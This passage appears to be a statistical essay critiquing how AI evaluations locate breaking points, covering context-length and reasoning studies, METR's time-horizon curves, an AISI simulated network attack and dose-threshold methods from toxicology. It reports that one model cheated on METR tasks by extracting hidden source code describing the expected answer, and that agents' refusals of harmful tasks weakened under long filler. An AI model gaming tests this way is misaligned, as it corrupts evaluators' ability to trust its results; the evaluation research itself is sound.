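A model needs a true accuracy of about 99% to reliably pass every setting in the sweep, even though the pass mark is 95%. The rule also passes models that should fail, since one with a true accuracy of 85%, and so three times the allowed error rate, still passes a given setting 18% of the time.

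False breaking points were probably rare in the chain test, because most models stayed at or near 100% accuracy up to 64 steps. If all 16 models had had a true accuracy of 95%, about 15 would have shown a breaking point, but only two did. The doubtful results are those for the few models whose accuracy was close to the threshold.

Islam and colleagues point out that the two small models with 19 correct answers out of 20 at 128 steps (interval 76% to 99%) would each have broken with one more wrong answer. A third model, phi4-reasoning:plus, had the same score. The summary lists all three as never breaking, while a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with 17 correct answers has a breaking point of 128. Every model answered the same prompts, so McNemar's test applies, and a difference of two correct answers can't give a p-value below 0.5.

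The small-computer version of phi-4-reasoning-plus also "never broke" on chains, but the evidence is even thinner. At 128 steps, 17 of its 20 attempts ran out of context or output space. Islam and colleagues exclude such attempts because they want to measure reasoning, not memory limits. That left three answers, all correct, and the lower bound of their Wilson interval is 44%. Someone using the model on the same hardware would have got no usable answer in 17 of 20 cases.

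Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest breaking point for irrelevant rules, at 32 rules, where it answered 18 of 20 prompts correctly (interval 70% to 97%). The sweep stopped there, so its accuracy at 64 and 128 rules is unknown. Three other models scored 80% at 128 rules and have a breaking point of 128, which looks four times better. Islam and colleagues call the Llama result the first clear drop. But Llama was the only one of the 16 models to break by 32 rules, and one or two would be expected to break by then through bad luck even if all 16 had a true accuracy of 99% at every setting up to that point.

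The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which answered only 14 of 20 prompts correctly at 128 steps. The sweep would have stopped earlier if this model had made more than one error in 20 at any of the seven shorter lengths, so it made at most seven errors in 140 attempts, assuming all those attempts were valid. Comparing seven errors in 140 with six in 20 gives p = 0.004 with Fisher's test, and if the model made no earlier errors, p is below 0.00001. This supports the claim that the model does worse on the longest chains, although p = 0.004 would not be significant after correcting for the choice among 16 models. For the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the same comparison gives a p-value between 0.003 and 0.23, depending on the number of earlier errors.

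The chain test has another weakness, which more runs would not fix. The correct answer is always "True", so a model that always answered "True" would score 100% at every length. The seven instruction-tuned models may have come close to doing this. In a further test, one premise contradicts the chain and the expected answer is "Indeterminate". Six of the seven never gave that answer, and the other gave it once in 320 attempts. They mostly still answered "True". Their perfect scores on long chains therefore don't show that they followed the chain. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark needs balanced answers.

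A small sample is enough for a result as extreme as the one on contradictions. With no correct answers in 40, the upper limit on accuracy is 9%, and chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between that and 95%. It is still unclear what the score means, because the prompt contains no instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict.

Islam and colleagues report Wilson intervals throughout but don't use them to determine the breaking points. They fairly describe the 95% line as "a point-estimate convention rather than a statistically certified cutoff", but a reader who sees only the table of breaking points will miss this.

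### Five methods applied to one data set

Wang and colleagues report a much more precise threshold. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 1,000 reading-comprehension questions about texts of different lengths. The model answered each question once, with the randomness switched off. They scored each answer by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 of its overlap with the reference answer. The average fell from 0.56 at 40% of the 128,000-token context window to 0.30 at 50%. Five methods for locating the drop gave results between 41.8% and 45.0%, with a median of 43.2% and a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. Wang and colleagues say this agreement validates the threshold.

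But all five methods used the same answers, so their spread measures how much the choice of method matters for this data set, not how far the threshold would move with another 1,000 questions. An unlucky group of questions at 45% of the window would shift all five estimates together.

The five methods also overlap heavily. Four use the same filter, which searches between 30% and 60% of the window for local peaks in the score, discards those followed by a recovery, and prefers those followed by a sustained decline. The fifth divides the texts into bins by length and takes the best-scoring bin between 35% and 55%. None of the five could have returned a threshold of 20% or 80%, and both search ranges are centred on 45%, close to the reported answer. Wang and colleagues list the shared filter as a limitation but still present the agreement as evidence of robustness.

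Before the search, they also remove all answers that score exactly 0 or exactly 1. They explain that a score of 0 may come from an invalid output and that perfect matches may not reflect the true pattern. Any answer that contains the reference text scores 1, so this step removes many of the model's clear successes along with its complete failures. The threshold therefore describes the remaining answers, most of which are partly correct.

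The data contain at least 20 questions in each tenth of the window, which allows a rough estimate of the sampling error. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the average of 20 has a standard error of 0.067. The average falls by about 0.025 per percentage point of the window, so the error in the location is nearly 3 points, or about 3,500 tokens. It could be smaller if the transition region contains more questions, or larger because the methods search for a peak, which is harder to locate than a crossing. Resampling the 1,000 questions and repeating all five searches would have given a better estimate than comparing the methods with one another.

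Theory doesn't provide independent support either. Wang and colleagues predict a collapse at 49% of the window from the way the model encodes token positions. But their formula multiplies a period of 62,832 tokens, which is 49% of the window, by a factor between 0.4 and 0.5, which gives 19% to 24%.

The study argues that using texts at their natural length gives stronger causal evidence than cutting or padding them, but the opposite seems more likely. Adding filler changes the length and keeps the question the same, whereas longer texts can differ from shorter ones in many ways. The short texts come from SQuAD, a set of questions on brief passages, and the long ones from NarrativeQA, which has questions about whole stories. The switch between data sets can't explain the drop between 40% and 50%, because the texts on both sides of the drop are stories. But longer stories may have harder questions,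 which could explain the drop.

The data support the modest claim that this model scored lower on the longer stories, with much of the decline near the middle of the context window. Wang and colleagues go further and advise users to stay below 40% of the window, about 51,200 tokens, for stable performance. They don't say what failure rate is acceptable, and the average score in that "stable" region is only 0.565.

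### When the threshold is the largest drop

Shen and colleagues studied a harder version of the problem, in which any of up to 100 steps might be the threshold. Their agent repairs real software bugs. When a run failed, they rebuilt the computer's state at intermediate steps, let the agent continue from each one several times, and counted how often it succeeded. They call the step where the chance of success drops most the decisive step.

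They begin with eight reruns every five steps, or every ten steps after step 50, and look more closely wherever the success rate falls by at least 25 percentage points between neighbouring points. With eight reruns, that is a difference of two successes. If the true chance of success is 50% at both points, a drop at least this large appears 23% of the time.

Shen and colleagues therefore add reruns to narrow the largest drops down to single steps and to bring the total on both sides of the largest drop to 32. The main agent's 47 failed runs took 15,576 reruns, an average of 331 each. Even so, the decisive step had 32 reruns on both sides in only 13 of the 47. In the others, the drop that had looked largest shrank when it got more reruns, and a smaller drop with fewer reruns took its place.

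This shrinkage is expected, because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually large partly by luck and tends to shrink on further testing. The location of the decisive step also changes. Shen and colleagues report both the first-round and final positions for ten runs. In four of these, the decisive step moved by ten steps or more, in one case from step 46 to step 97.

They also tested the procedure on artificial data generated from their fitted curves, where they knew the right answer. The full schedule found the exact step in 28% of cases and came within three steps in 47%. Without the extra reruns around the largest drop, the procedure found the exact step in 16%. The task is difficult partly because many failures have no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, no step accounted for half of the loss.

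To check repeatability, Shen and colleagues repeated the first round at 30 points. The median difference between the two success rates was zero, but 15 of the points agreed trivially because the agent failed every time in both rounds. At the other 15, the two results matched exactly in six cases, the median difference was one success in eight, and the largest was three in eight.

The study's main finding is about AI judges that read a transcript and name the agent's first mistake. Shen and colleagues measured the chance of success just before and just after 95 of the steps these judges named, with at least 16 reruns on each side, and saw no drop at 64 of them. This is good evidence against large drops but weaker evidence against small ones, because a fall from 50% to 20% would go unseen only about 5% of the time, and a fall from 50% to 40% about 35% of the time.

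Shen and colleagues also report a *point of no return*, the step from which the chance of success stays below 15%. To certify one, they increase the reruns to at least 24 and require a one-sided 95% upper limit below 15%. With no successes in 24 reruns, the upper Wilson limit is 10%. All 47 runs have such a point. This finding is much more reliable than the decisive step, because it requires comparing one state with a preset limit rather than ranking dozens of noisy drops.

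The same kind of selection inflates the scores in Messenger's study of a scan for open models whose safety training has been removed or altered. The scan runs 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts through a model and finds the direction in its internal activations that separates the two sets. The score is the distance between the sets along that direction, in standard deviations, and a model passes if its score is above 3.5. Messenger computed scores for three concepts in each of 14 models and resampled the prompt pairs to get a bootstrap interval for each score. Of the 42 intervals, 26 include 3.5, so for most scores the verdict could change with a different set of prompts.

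The scan uses the same prompts to pick the direction and to measure the distance, which makes the score too high. In one case, the published score of 8.37 lies above its interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval.

That recommendation can reject models that rarely comply with harmful requests. On the harmful-content concept, eight of the 14 models pass by their score, but only two would pass by the lower end of their interval. The stricter rule correctly rejects two altered models that pass by their score and that complied with nearly every harmful request in a separate test. But it also rejects Google's standard Gemma 2 9B, which complied with only 5% of those requests. A cutoff anywhere between 2.53 and 2.79 for the lower ends would have rejected all the altered models and those that never had safety training, and accepted every standard model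 except Mistral 7B, which complied with 95% of the requests. But no one could have known to choose that range without seeing the results, and it is very narrow compared with the intervals, whose median width is 3.4.

### Measuring change without locating it

*When Refusals Fail* uses no formal threshold rule. The researchers took 44 harmful tasks and harmless counterparts from AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. They gave the agents detailed instructions so that planning ability would matter less, then added filler of increasing length. Grok 4 Fast's performance on harmless tasks fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of filler and reached zero at 200,000. A drop of this size is convincing with 44 tasks and three or more repeats, but the data can't locate it more precisely than between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

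The point where a model breaks down also depends on the filler. Performance declined more slowly when the filler came before the task than when it came after. For GPT-4.1-nano, passages of fiction reduced performance less than random tokens did, and descriptions of other tasks reduced it more. The researchers generated the random tokens with a fixed seed and gave every model the same filler, so the agreement between models at 100,000 tokens comes partly from the shared text.

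The refusal rates are harder to interpret because the reported figures are inconsistent. According to the abstract, Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate falls from about 80% to about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the results section describes a fall to half the original rate, or about 40%. Sampling error can't explain the discrepancy. Even if the repeats of each task add no information, 44 tasks give a Wilson interval of 4% to 22% around a rate of 10%, and 27% to 55% around a rate of 40%. Both intervals lie far below 80%, so either rate would support the claim that refusals became less common, but the rate at 200,000 tokens is uncertain by a factor of four.

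GPT-4.1-nano went the other way, from about 5% refusals to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens, and then refused less often again at 800,000. A single onset would be a poor summary of that curve. The researchers also suspect that something other than safety training causes some of these refusals. (The error bars in the study show one standard deviation, so readers shouldn't use them as 95% intervals.)

Mittal asks a question that pooled data can answer better, namely whether success falls faster under one condition than under another. The study covers nine models and 10,664 task attempts. In three of its four types of task, the model works through a list of operations, such as updates to several account balances, and Mittal presents the same operations in three ways:

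- One instruction per turn, with the whole conversation kept in the context.
- One instruction per turn, with a shortened history.
- All instructions at once, in a single turn.

Mittal measures the decline by the slope of the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the number of successes per failure. Each doubling of the number of operations lowers the log-odds by 0.44 with the full history, 0.69 with the shortened history and 0.40 with a single turn, so the odds of success fall by about 36%, 50% and 33%. For example, a model that succeeds 80% of the time with two operations would succeed about 41% of the time with 32 operations if it had the full history, and about 20% if it had the shortened one.

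The full and shortened histories differ clearly (p = 0.000003), and Mittal can establish this without knowing where any model starts to fail. The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.05, so the slope is steeper by roughly 0.15 to 0.35. Mittal reports no significant difference between the single turn and the full history (p = 0.51). The interval for that difference runs from about 0.08 steeper to 0.16 shallower, which rules out a much faster decline but allows one a third slower.

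Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline. The design doesn't fully support this, because shortening the history also removes information the model needs, such as its own earlier work, and none of the three conditions adds irrelevant text while keeping the number of steps fixed. *When Refusals Fail* added irrelevant text, and its agents got much worse. The two results are compatible, because 32 short instructions probably take up far less context than 100,000 tokens of filler.

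In the remaining type of task, an agent follows a hidden chain by inspecting one node after another. All the published success rates are multiples of 1/15, which suggests 15 trials for each model and length. Seven of the nine models succeeded in all 15 trials with two steps, but those seven together succeeded in only 14 of 105 trials with 16 steps. Fifteen trials per model are enough to detect changes this large, since even the smallest drop among the seven, from 15 successes to five, has p = 0.0002.

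The same trials are much weaker evidence of where the drop begins. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in all 15 trials at four steps, in 13 at eight and in two at 16. Fifteen successes in 15 trials are compatible with a true success rate of 80%, so the model may already have been failing at four steps, although Mittal presents it as perfect there, with a cliff beyond the usual test range.

Mittal also makes claims that go beyond the data. The abstract says every model falls from near-perfect success to near zero on this task, but Llama 3.2 1B never succeeded at any length, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite never exceeded eight successes in 15. The study also projects 42% success on eight-step tasks from a mean reliability of 61% per step. If steps succeed independently, the projected rate should be 0.61^8, or about 2%. The 42% figure may be an average of separate projections for each model and task, which would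 give a lot of weight to the most reliable ones and would not describe any particular model.

### Fresh runs at the suspected threshold

An evaluator who wants to locate a breaking point can use a small first pass to find a candidate and then test it on new data. If Islam and colleagues had run 50 new prompts whenever a model fell below their line, they could have confirmed the breaking point only when the whole Wilson interval for the new accuracy lay below 95%. Confirmation would take at least six errors. A model with a true accuracy of 95% makes six or more errors in 50 prompts about 4% of the time, so its chance of a false breaking point anywhere in the sweep would drop from 91% to about 8%. Retesting this model would add roughly 100 prompts on average to the 160 in the sweep. The retest would also miss some real failures, since a model with a true accuracy of 85% would fail both tests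 at a given setting 64% of the time, compared with 82% for the first test alone.

The evaluator has to analyze the new prompts separately from the original 20, because combining them would leave the bad luck that triggered the retest in the estimate. Shen and colleagues keep the first eight reruns when they raise a total to 32, so a quarter of the evidence for a large drop can come from the reruns that drew attention to it.

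Another part of their study did use entirely fresh runs. They looked for a *restart point* in each failed run, the earliest step at which abandoning the run and starting over seemed to improve the chance of success by at least ten percentage points. They found one in 30 of the 47 failed runs and started the agent afresh eight times for each. From their earlier data, they predicted that 45% of these new attempts would succeed, and 39% did (interval 33% to 45%).

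In 13 of the 30 cases, the restart point was step 0, before the agent had done anything. Continuing from step 0 is the same as starting over, so the apparent advantage in these cases was sampling error. The procedure had picked tasks on which the original eight attempts happened to go well and the later reruns badly. When Shen and colleagues tried again, the success rate was below the prediction in nine of the 13 cases and above it in none, which they attribute to selection.

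Across all 30 cases, starting over still did better than the estimated 26% for continuing. But the researchers repeated only the restarts. The 26% estimate comes from the same data they used to choose the restart points, and that choice favours steps where the estimate happened to be low, so the advantage of 13 percentage points may still be too large.

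## Thresholds in evaluations of frontier models

The best-known threshold in AI evaluation is the time horizon published by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. People often cite its chart of rising time horizons when they argue about how fast AI is advancing. METR reads the threshold off a curve fitted to all of a model's results, not just those at a single task length.

### From task results to a time horizon

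*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Human time measures the difficulty of the tasks, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 16 hours.

The version of the test that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it has no usable times and relies on an expert's estimate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model being tested attempts each task six times independently, and each attempt passes or fails.

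The curve has two adjustable numbers:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success declines. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 1/2. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable. The length at which the curve predicts some other success rate q follows by solving for t:

t = h · (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

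For an 80% horizon, 1/q − 1 is 1/4.

METR calculates a confidence interval by resampling the results many times and refitting the curve each time. It first samples from about 80 families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then runs of each task. Sampling whole families and tasks accounts for the correlation between repeated runs.

### What a curve gains and what it assumes

A similar curve fits the invented sweep of context lengths, with the failure rate rising with the number of tokens. At 40,000 tokens the curve gives a failure rate of 16%, with an approximate 95% interval from 5% to 39%. The five clean runs at that length alone gave an estimate of 0% and an interval from 0% to 43%. The upper limit hardly improves, but the best estimate changes a lot because the curve also uses the failures at longer lengths. A developer who looked at the curve would probably not write "safe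 up to 40,000 tokens".

Fitting a curve requires an assumption about its shape. The next table compares a curve that uses the logarithm of the context length, which corresponds to METR's method, with one that uses the length itself.

| Failure rate | Length, logarithmic curve | Approximate 95% interval | Length, linear curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70,000 | 51,000 to 98,000 | 70,000 |
| 10% | 34,000 | 20,000 to 57,000 | 35,000 |
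| 1% | 15,000 | 5,000 to 48,000 | below zero |

The two curves agree closely at 50% and 10%, where the sweep has results on both sides. At 1% the linear curve gives a negative number of tokens, which is impossible. Forty runs are too few to determine which curve is right at such low failure rates. The interval in the table assumes the logarithmic curve is correct, so it doesn't include this uncertainty.

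METR's data show the same strengths and weaknesses. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated 14 models, the new horizons generally fell within the old intervals. However, *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a fitted horizon of 59 minutes although it succeeded at almost 60% of attempts on tasks of one to two hours. The model failed every attempt on tasks of two to four hours, which pulled the curve down. A fitted curve is meant to smooth over a few noisy results, but this one ran below the 95% intervals for two neighbouring ranges of task length, so its shape was probably wrong too.

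METR (2026) examined such problems in a March note on its modelling assumptions. One test used data from Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon. Like other models, it occasionally fails tasks that take a human only a few minutes. METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model does at least as well as the real one on every task, yet its 50% horizon is 9 hours instead of 12.

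The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, and it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without them, the curve can drop more steeply, which lowers the 50% horizon and nearly doubles the 80% horizon.

METR also tried about ten other curves and fitting methods on Opus 4.6. Their estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. The version that used the same steepness (β) for all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Estimating β separately for each model apparently adds more error through noise than it removes.

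The choice of tasks matters even more. When METR dropped the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, while the horizons of most other models changed by no more than 10%. METR attributes the drop to the loss of the model's high scores on RE-Bench, a set of only five AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench ones, which makes leaked answers a less likely explanation.

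The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that seem longest are therefore likely to be overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. A rough correction lowers the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR considers this very uncertain. Most of these alternatives stay inside the published interval, which often extends a factor of two in each direction. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, wrote in a separate piece for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

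### Models at the end of the scale

METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The words "at least" reflect the range of the tasks rather than the lower confidence limit, which is 8.5 hours. When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

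Few tasks in the suite are that long, and none is longer than 30 hours. A curve can locate a threshold well only if there are results on both sides of it, and for the strongest models the suite has almost no tasks longer than the threshold. The upper end of the interval, 55 hours, is almost twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring of individual runs caused larger problems than the number of tasks. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same tools. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depends on how an evaluator counts such runs:

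| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20. The interval from 5 to 40 hours reflects none of this uncertainty, because resampling does not measure how the result would change under another scoring rule. Excluding the cheating runs removes all data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and the resulting upper limit is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

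METR considers none of the three values robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. This is reasonable, because a broad comparison doesn't require a precise threshold.

Later in 2026 METR changed what it measured. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of conceptual reasoning, according to METR's summary (2026). In November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks, according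 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Longer tasks help to estimate the far end of the curve if their human completion times are accurate. Open-ended tasks pose a different problem because someone has to judge success. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. If a model never succeeds at such a task, evaluators can't measure its threshold and can only put an upper limit on its success rate.

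### Extrapolating to high reliability

Many users need a success rate far above 50%. The formula gives a horizon for any rate, so it is tempting to calculate one for 99%. Take a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. The ratio between them fixes the steepness:

β = ln 4 / ln(16/3.1) ≈ 0.845

The 99% horizon is then 16 hours · (1/99)^(1/0.845), or about 4 minutes.

A different curve gives a different answer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that each further minute of human time carries the same risk of failure. Success then declines like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life T:

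P(success) = (1/2)^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, because the agent has to get through two equally risky stretches. The horizon for a success rate q is therefore T · ln(q)/ln(0.5), where T is the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the half-life, or about 14 minutes for a half-life of 16 hours.

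| Success rate | Logistic curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 14 minutes |

Both columns are illustrations, not measurements of what the model can do reliably. The constant-hazard curve has only one parameter, so it cannot pass through both known points. If it passes through the 80% point instead, the 50% horizon is 9.6 hours and the 99% horizon is 8 minutes. Ord found that his curve fitted METR's early data about as well as the logistic curve overall, better for some models and worse for others. He presented it as a rough regularity and left open whether it would hold for other tasks.

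Even if the logistic shape were exactly right, the estimated 99% horizon would be very sensitive to errors in the 80% horizon. With the 50% horizon held at 16 hours, an 80% horizon of 4 hours would give a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while an 80% horizon of 2 hours would give about 1 minute. An error of a factor of two is realistic, since alternative fits raised METR's 80% horizons for recent models by up to 100%. By the same formula, the hypothetical version of Opus 4.6 that never fails short tasks would have a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for the real model.

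METR does not report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single broken task could change the result. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons. That may be right, but a user who wants to know whether a model will fail at most once in a hundred attempts needs an estimate of the 99% horizon itself as well as its growth rate.

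### Two reanalyses of the data

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, so going from 3 to 30 minutes adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption using results from 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, shared by all models, whose slope could vary but never become negative.

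The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for an AI. Outside that range, the curve is close to a straight line. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold.

To check that the extra flexibility didn't merely fit noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions of their method predicted better on all 12 accuracy measures than a curve with the same steepness for every model, which in turn nearly always predicted better than METR's standard method. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the period of GPT-4, and some of their new estimates lie outside METR's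 intervals. For the strongest models, all the curves nearly coincide. The reanalysis therefore changes the estimates for earlier models more than the current ones, and it can't show whether the trend line stays straight for tasks longer than those in the data.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that all runs of one model at one task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent and followed the fitted curve. As with repeated prompts, the extra runs of a task therefore add little information. METR explains that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take 90 minutes to 3 hours, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user can therefore expect a success rate near 50% on few of the individual tasks of that length.

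This variation between tasks also affects a debate about whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they progress through a task. Several researchers saw that success declines more slowly with task length than it would under a constant hazard, and concluded that the hazard falls during a task. Ord adopted this view in early 2026. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a horizon curve cannot support this conclusion.

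Suppose, for example, that an agent has a constant hazard on every task, with a half-life of 40 hours on easy tasks and 4 hours on hard ones, and that half of the tasks at each length are easy. Its average success rate is 56% at 8 hours and 41% at 16 hours. With a single constant hazard, doubling the length would square the success rate, giving 31% at 16 hours. The hazard seems to fall only because most of the successes on longer tasks come from the easy ones. Zhao proves that any logistic curve with β of at most 1 could arise from such a mixture. The same curve could also arise if the hazard rose within every task.

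Repeated runs can help distinguish these cases. If the hazard is constant within a task, two runs of an 8-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a 16-hour task of the same kind. In the example, both 8-hour runs succeed 41% of the time, the same as the success rate of a single 16-hour run. If the hazard falls during a task, two successes are as likely as one success on a task more than twice as long, and if it rises, on a task less than twice as long.

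Zhao estimated this factor from METR's public data. For models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the median was about 1.3 in the older release and 1.4 in the newer one. No model's 95% interval lay entirely above two in any of the main analyses, so the data provide no evidence that the hazard falls.

The evidence that it rises is weaker. Runs launched together may share a fault and so agree for reasons unrelated to the task, which would lower the factor. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches. All five leading models in the older data still had intervals below two, but only three of the five leading models that allowed this check in the newer data had such intervals. Zhao also ran the analysis on only the tasks with measured human times, using pairs of runs from any batch, and found that none of the ten leading models in the newer data had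 an interval below two.

The method also relies on assumptions that the data can't verify, including that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. A factor below two could mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time. Deciding between the explanations would require running the same task at several lengths.

Agreement between runs matters more for choosing an operating point than the direction of the hazard. A 4-minute limit from the logistic curve gives little protection to an operator whose task is one of the short ones that the model always fails.

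### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network takes place on a *cyber range*, a computer network built for practice attacks. AISI gave ten attempts each to two versions of Claude Mythos Preview and to OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Model | Completed attacks | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
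| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

All three models completed the attack at least once. This proves that they can carry out the whole sequence, provided the evaluator has checked that they didn't exploit a fault in the simulation.

The results are much weaker evidence for a ranking. The later version of Mythos Preview completed twice as many attacks as the earlier one, but the difference is not statistically significant (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). If the true completion rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts per model would produce a significant difference only about 12% of the time. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 50 attempts per model. The later version may well be better, and other tests may show it, but 20 attempts are too few to establish it here.

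Equal counts do not show equal ability either, since the 95% interval for the difference in completion rate between GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview runs from −36 to +36 percentage points. All of these figures describe one network. More attempts would measure the completion rate on that network more precisely, but a model that does better on it could do worse on another.

Ten attempts are also too few to rule the capability out. A model that completes the attack 10% of the time would fail all ten attempts in 35% of evaluations. An attacker can keep trying, and in 30 attempts the same model would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

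## The same problem in toxicology and early drug trials

Toxicologists have long estimated safe doses from small groups of animals, and cancer researchers choose doses for new drugs after treating only three to six patients at each dose. Both fields adopted simple rules for estimating a threshold from such data, and statisticians have proposed replacements for both rules. Chemical regulators now recommend the replacement, but most cancer trials still use the old rule.

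### The highest dose with no observed effect

In a typical toxicity study, several groups of animals receive different doses of a chemical and a control group receives none. The *no-observed-adverse-effect level* (NOAEL) is the highest tested dose at which harm is not significantly more common than in the control group. Regulators set a limit for human exposure by dividing the NOAEL by safety factors, which account for uncertainties such as the possibility that humans may be more sensitive than rats.

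This rule is weak because small studies rarely find significant effects. Suppose the control group stays healthy, and the researchers use the one-sided version of Fisher's exact test, which looks only for an increase in harm. With ten animals per group, three affected animals give p = C(10, 3)/C(20, 3) = 0.105, so a dose that harmed 30% of the group counts as having no effect. With 50 animals per group, five affected animals give p = 0.028, so an observed rate of only 10% counts as an effect.

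| Animals per group | Most affected animals that still count as "no effect" | Chance that a dose harming 20% of animals passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 (30%) | 88% |
| 20 | 4 (20%) | 63% |
| 50 | 4 (8%) | 2% |

Smaller studies therefore tend to report higher "safe" doses, just as some onset rules place the onset later with fewer runs. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012), simulations and reanalyses of animal data suggest that the true increase in harm at the NOAEL averages about 5% to 20%, not zero. The NOAEL also must be one of the tested doses, and it doesn't account for the shape of the dose-response curve. If no dose shows a significant effect, the highest dose tested becomes the NOAEL.

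This last feature gives an absurd answer for the invented sweep. With 10,000 tokens as the control, even the three failures in five at 80,000 tokens are not significant (one-sided p = 0.083), so the "no-effect" length is 80,000 tokens, the longest tested, even though the model failed more often than not there. Schreiber and Goldstein's safe step follows the same logic, though with far more data.

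### The benchmark dose

Crump proposed an alternative in 1984, the *benchmark dose*. Instead of asking which doses differ significantly from the control, the researcher chooses an effect size in advance and estimates the dose that causes it. For harms that an animal either has or doesn't have, the usual measure is the *extra risk*:

extra risk at dose d = (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

Here P(d) is the probability of harm at dose d, and P(0) is the probability without exposure. If 20% of control animals develop a tumour and 28% do at some dose, the extra risk is 0.08/0.80, or 10%. The researcher fits a curve to the results at all doses, finds the dose at which the curve reaches the chosen extra risk, and calculates a confidence interval for that dose. The lower end of the interval, usually a one-sided 95% confidence limit, is the starting point for a safety limit.

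A small study now leads to a lower dose instead of a higher one, because its interval is wider. In the invented sweep, the logarithmic curve reaches a 10% failure rate at 34,000 tokens, and the one-sided lower limit is roughly 22,000. With 25 runs per length and the same failure rates, the estimate would stay at 34,000 but the lower limit would rise to about 28,000. More runs can therefore justify a longer context, whereas under the NOAEL rule they can only shorten it.

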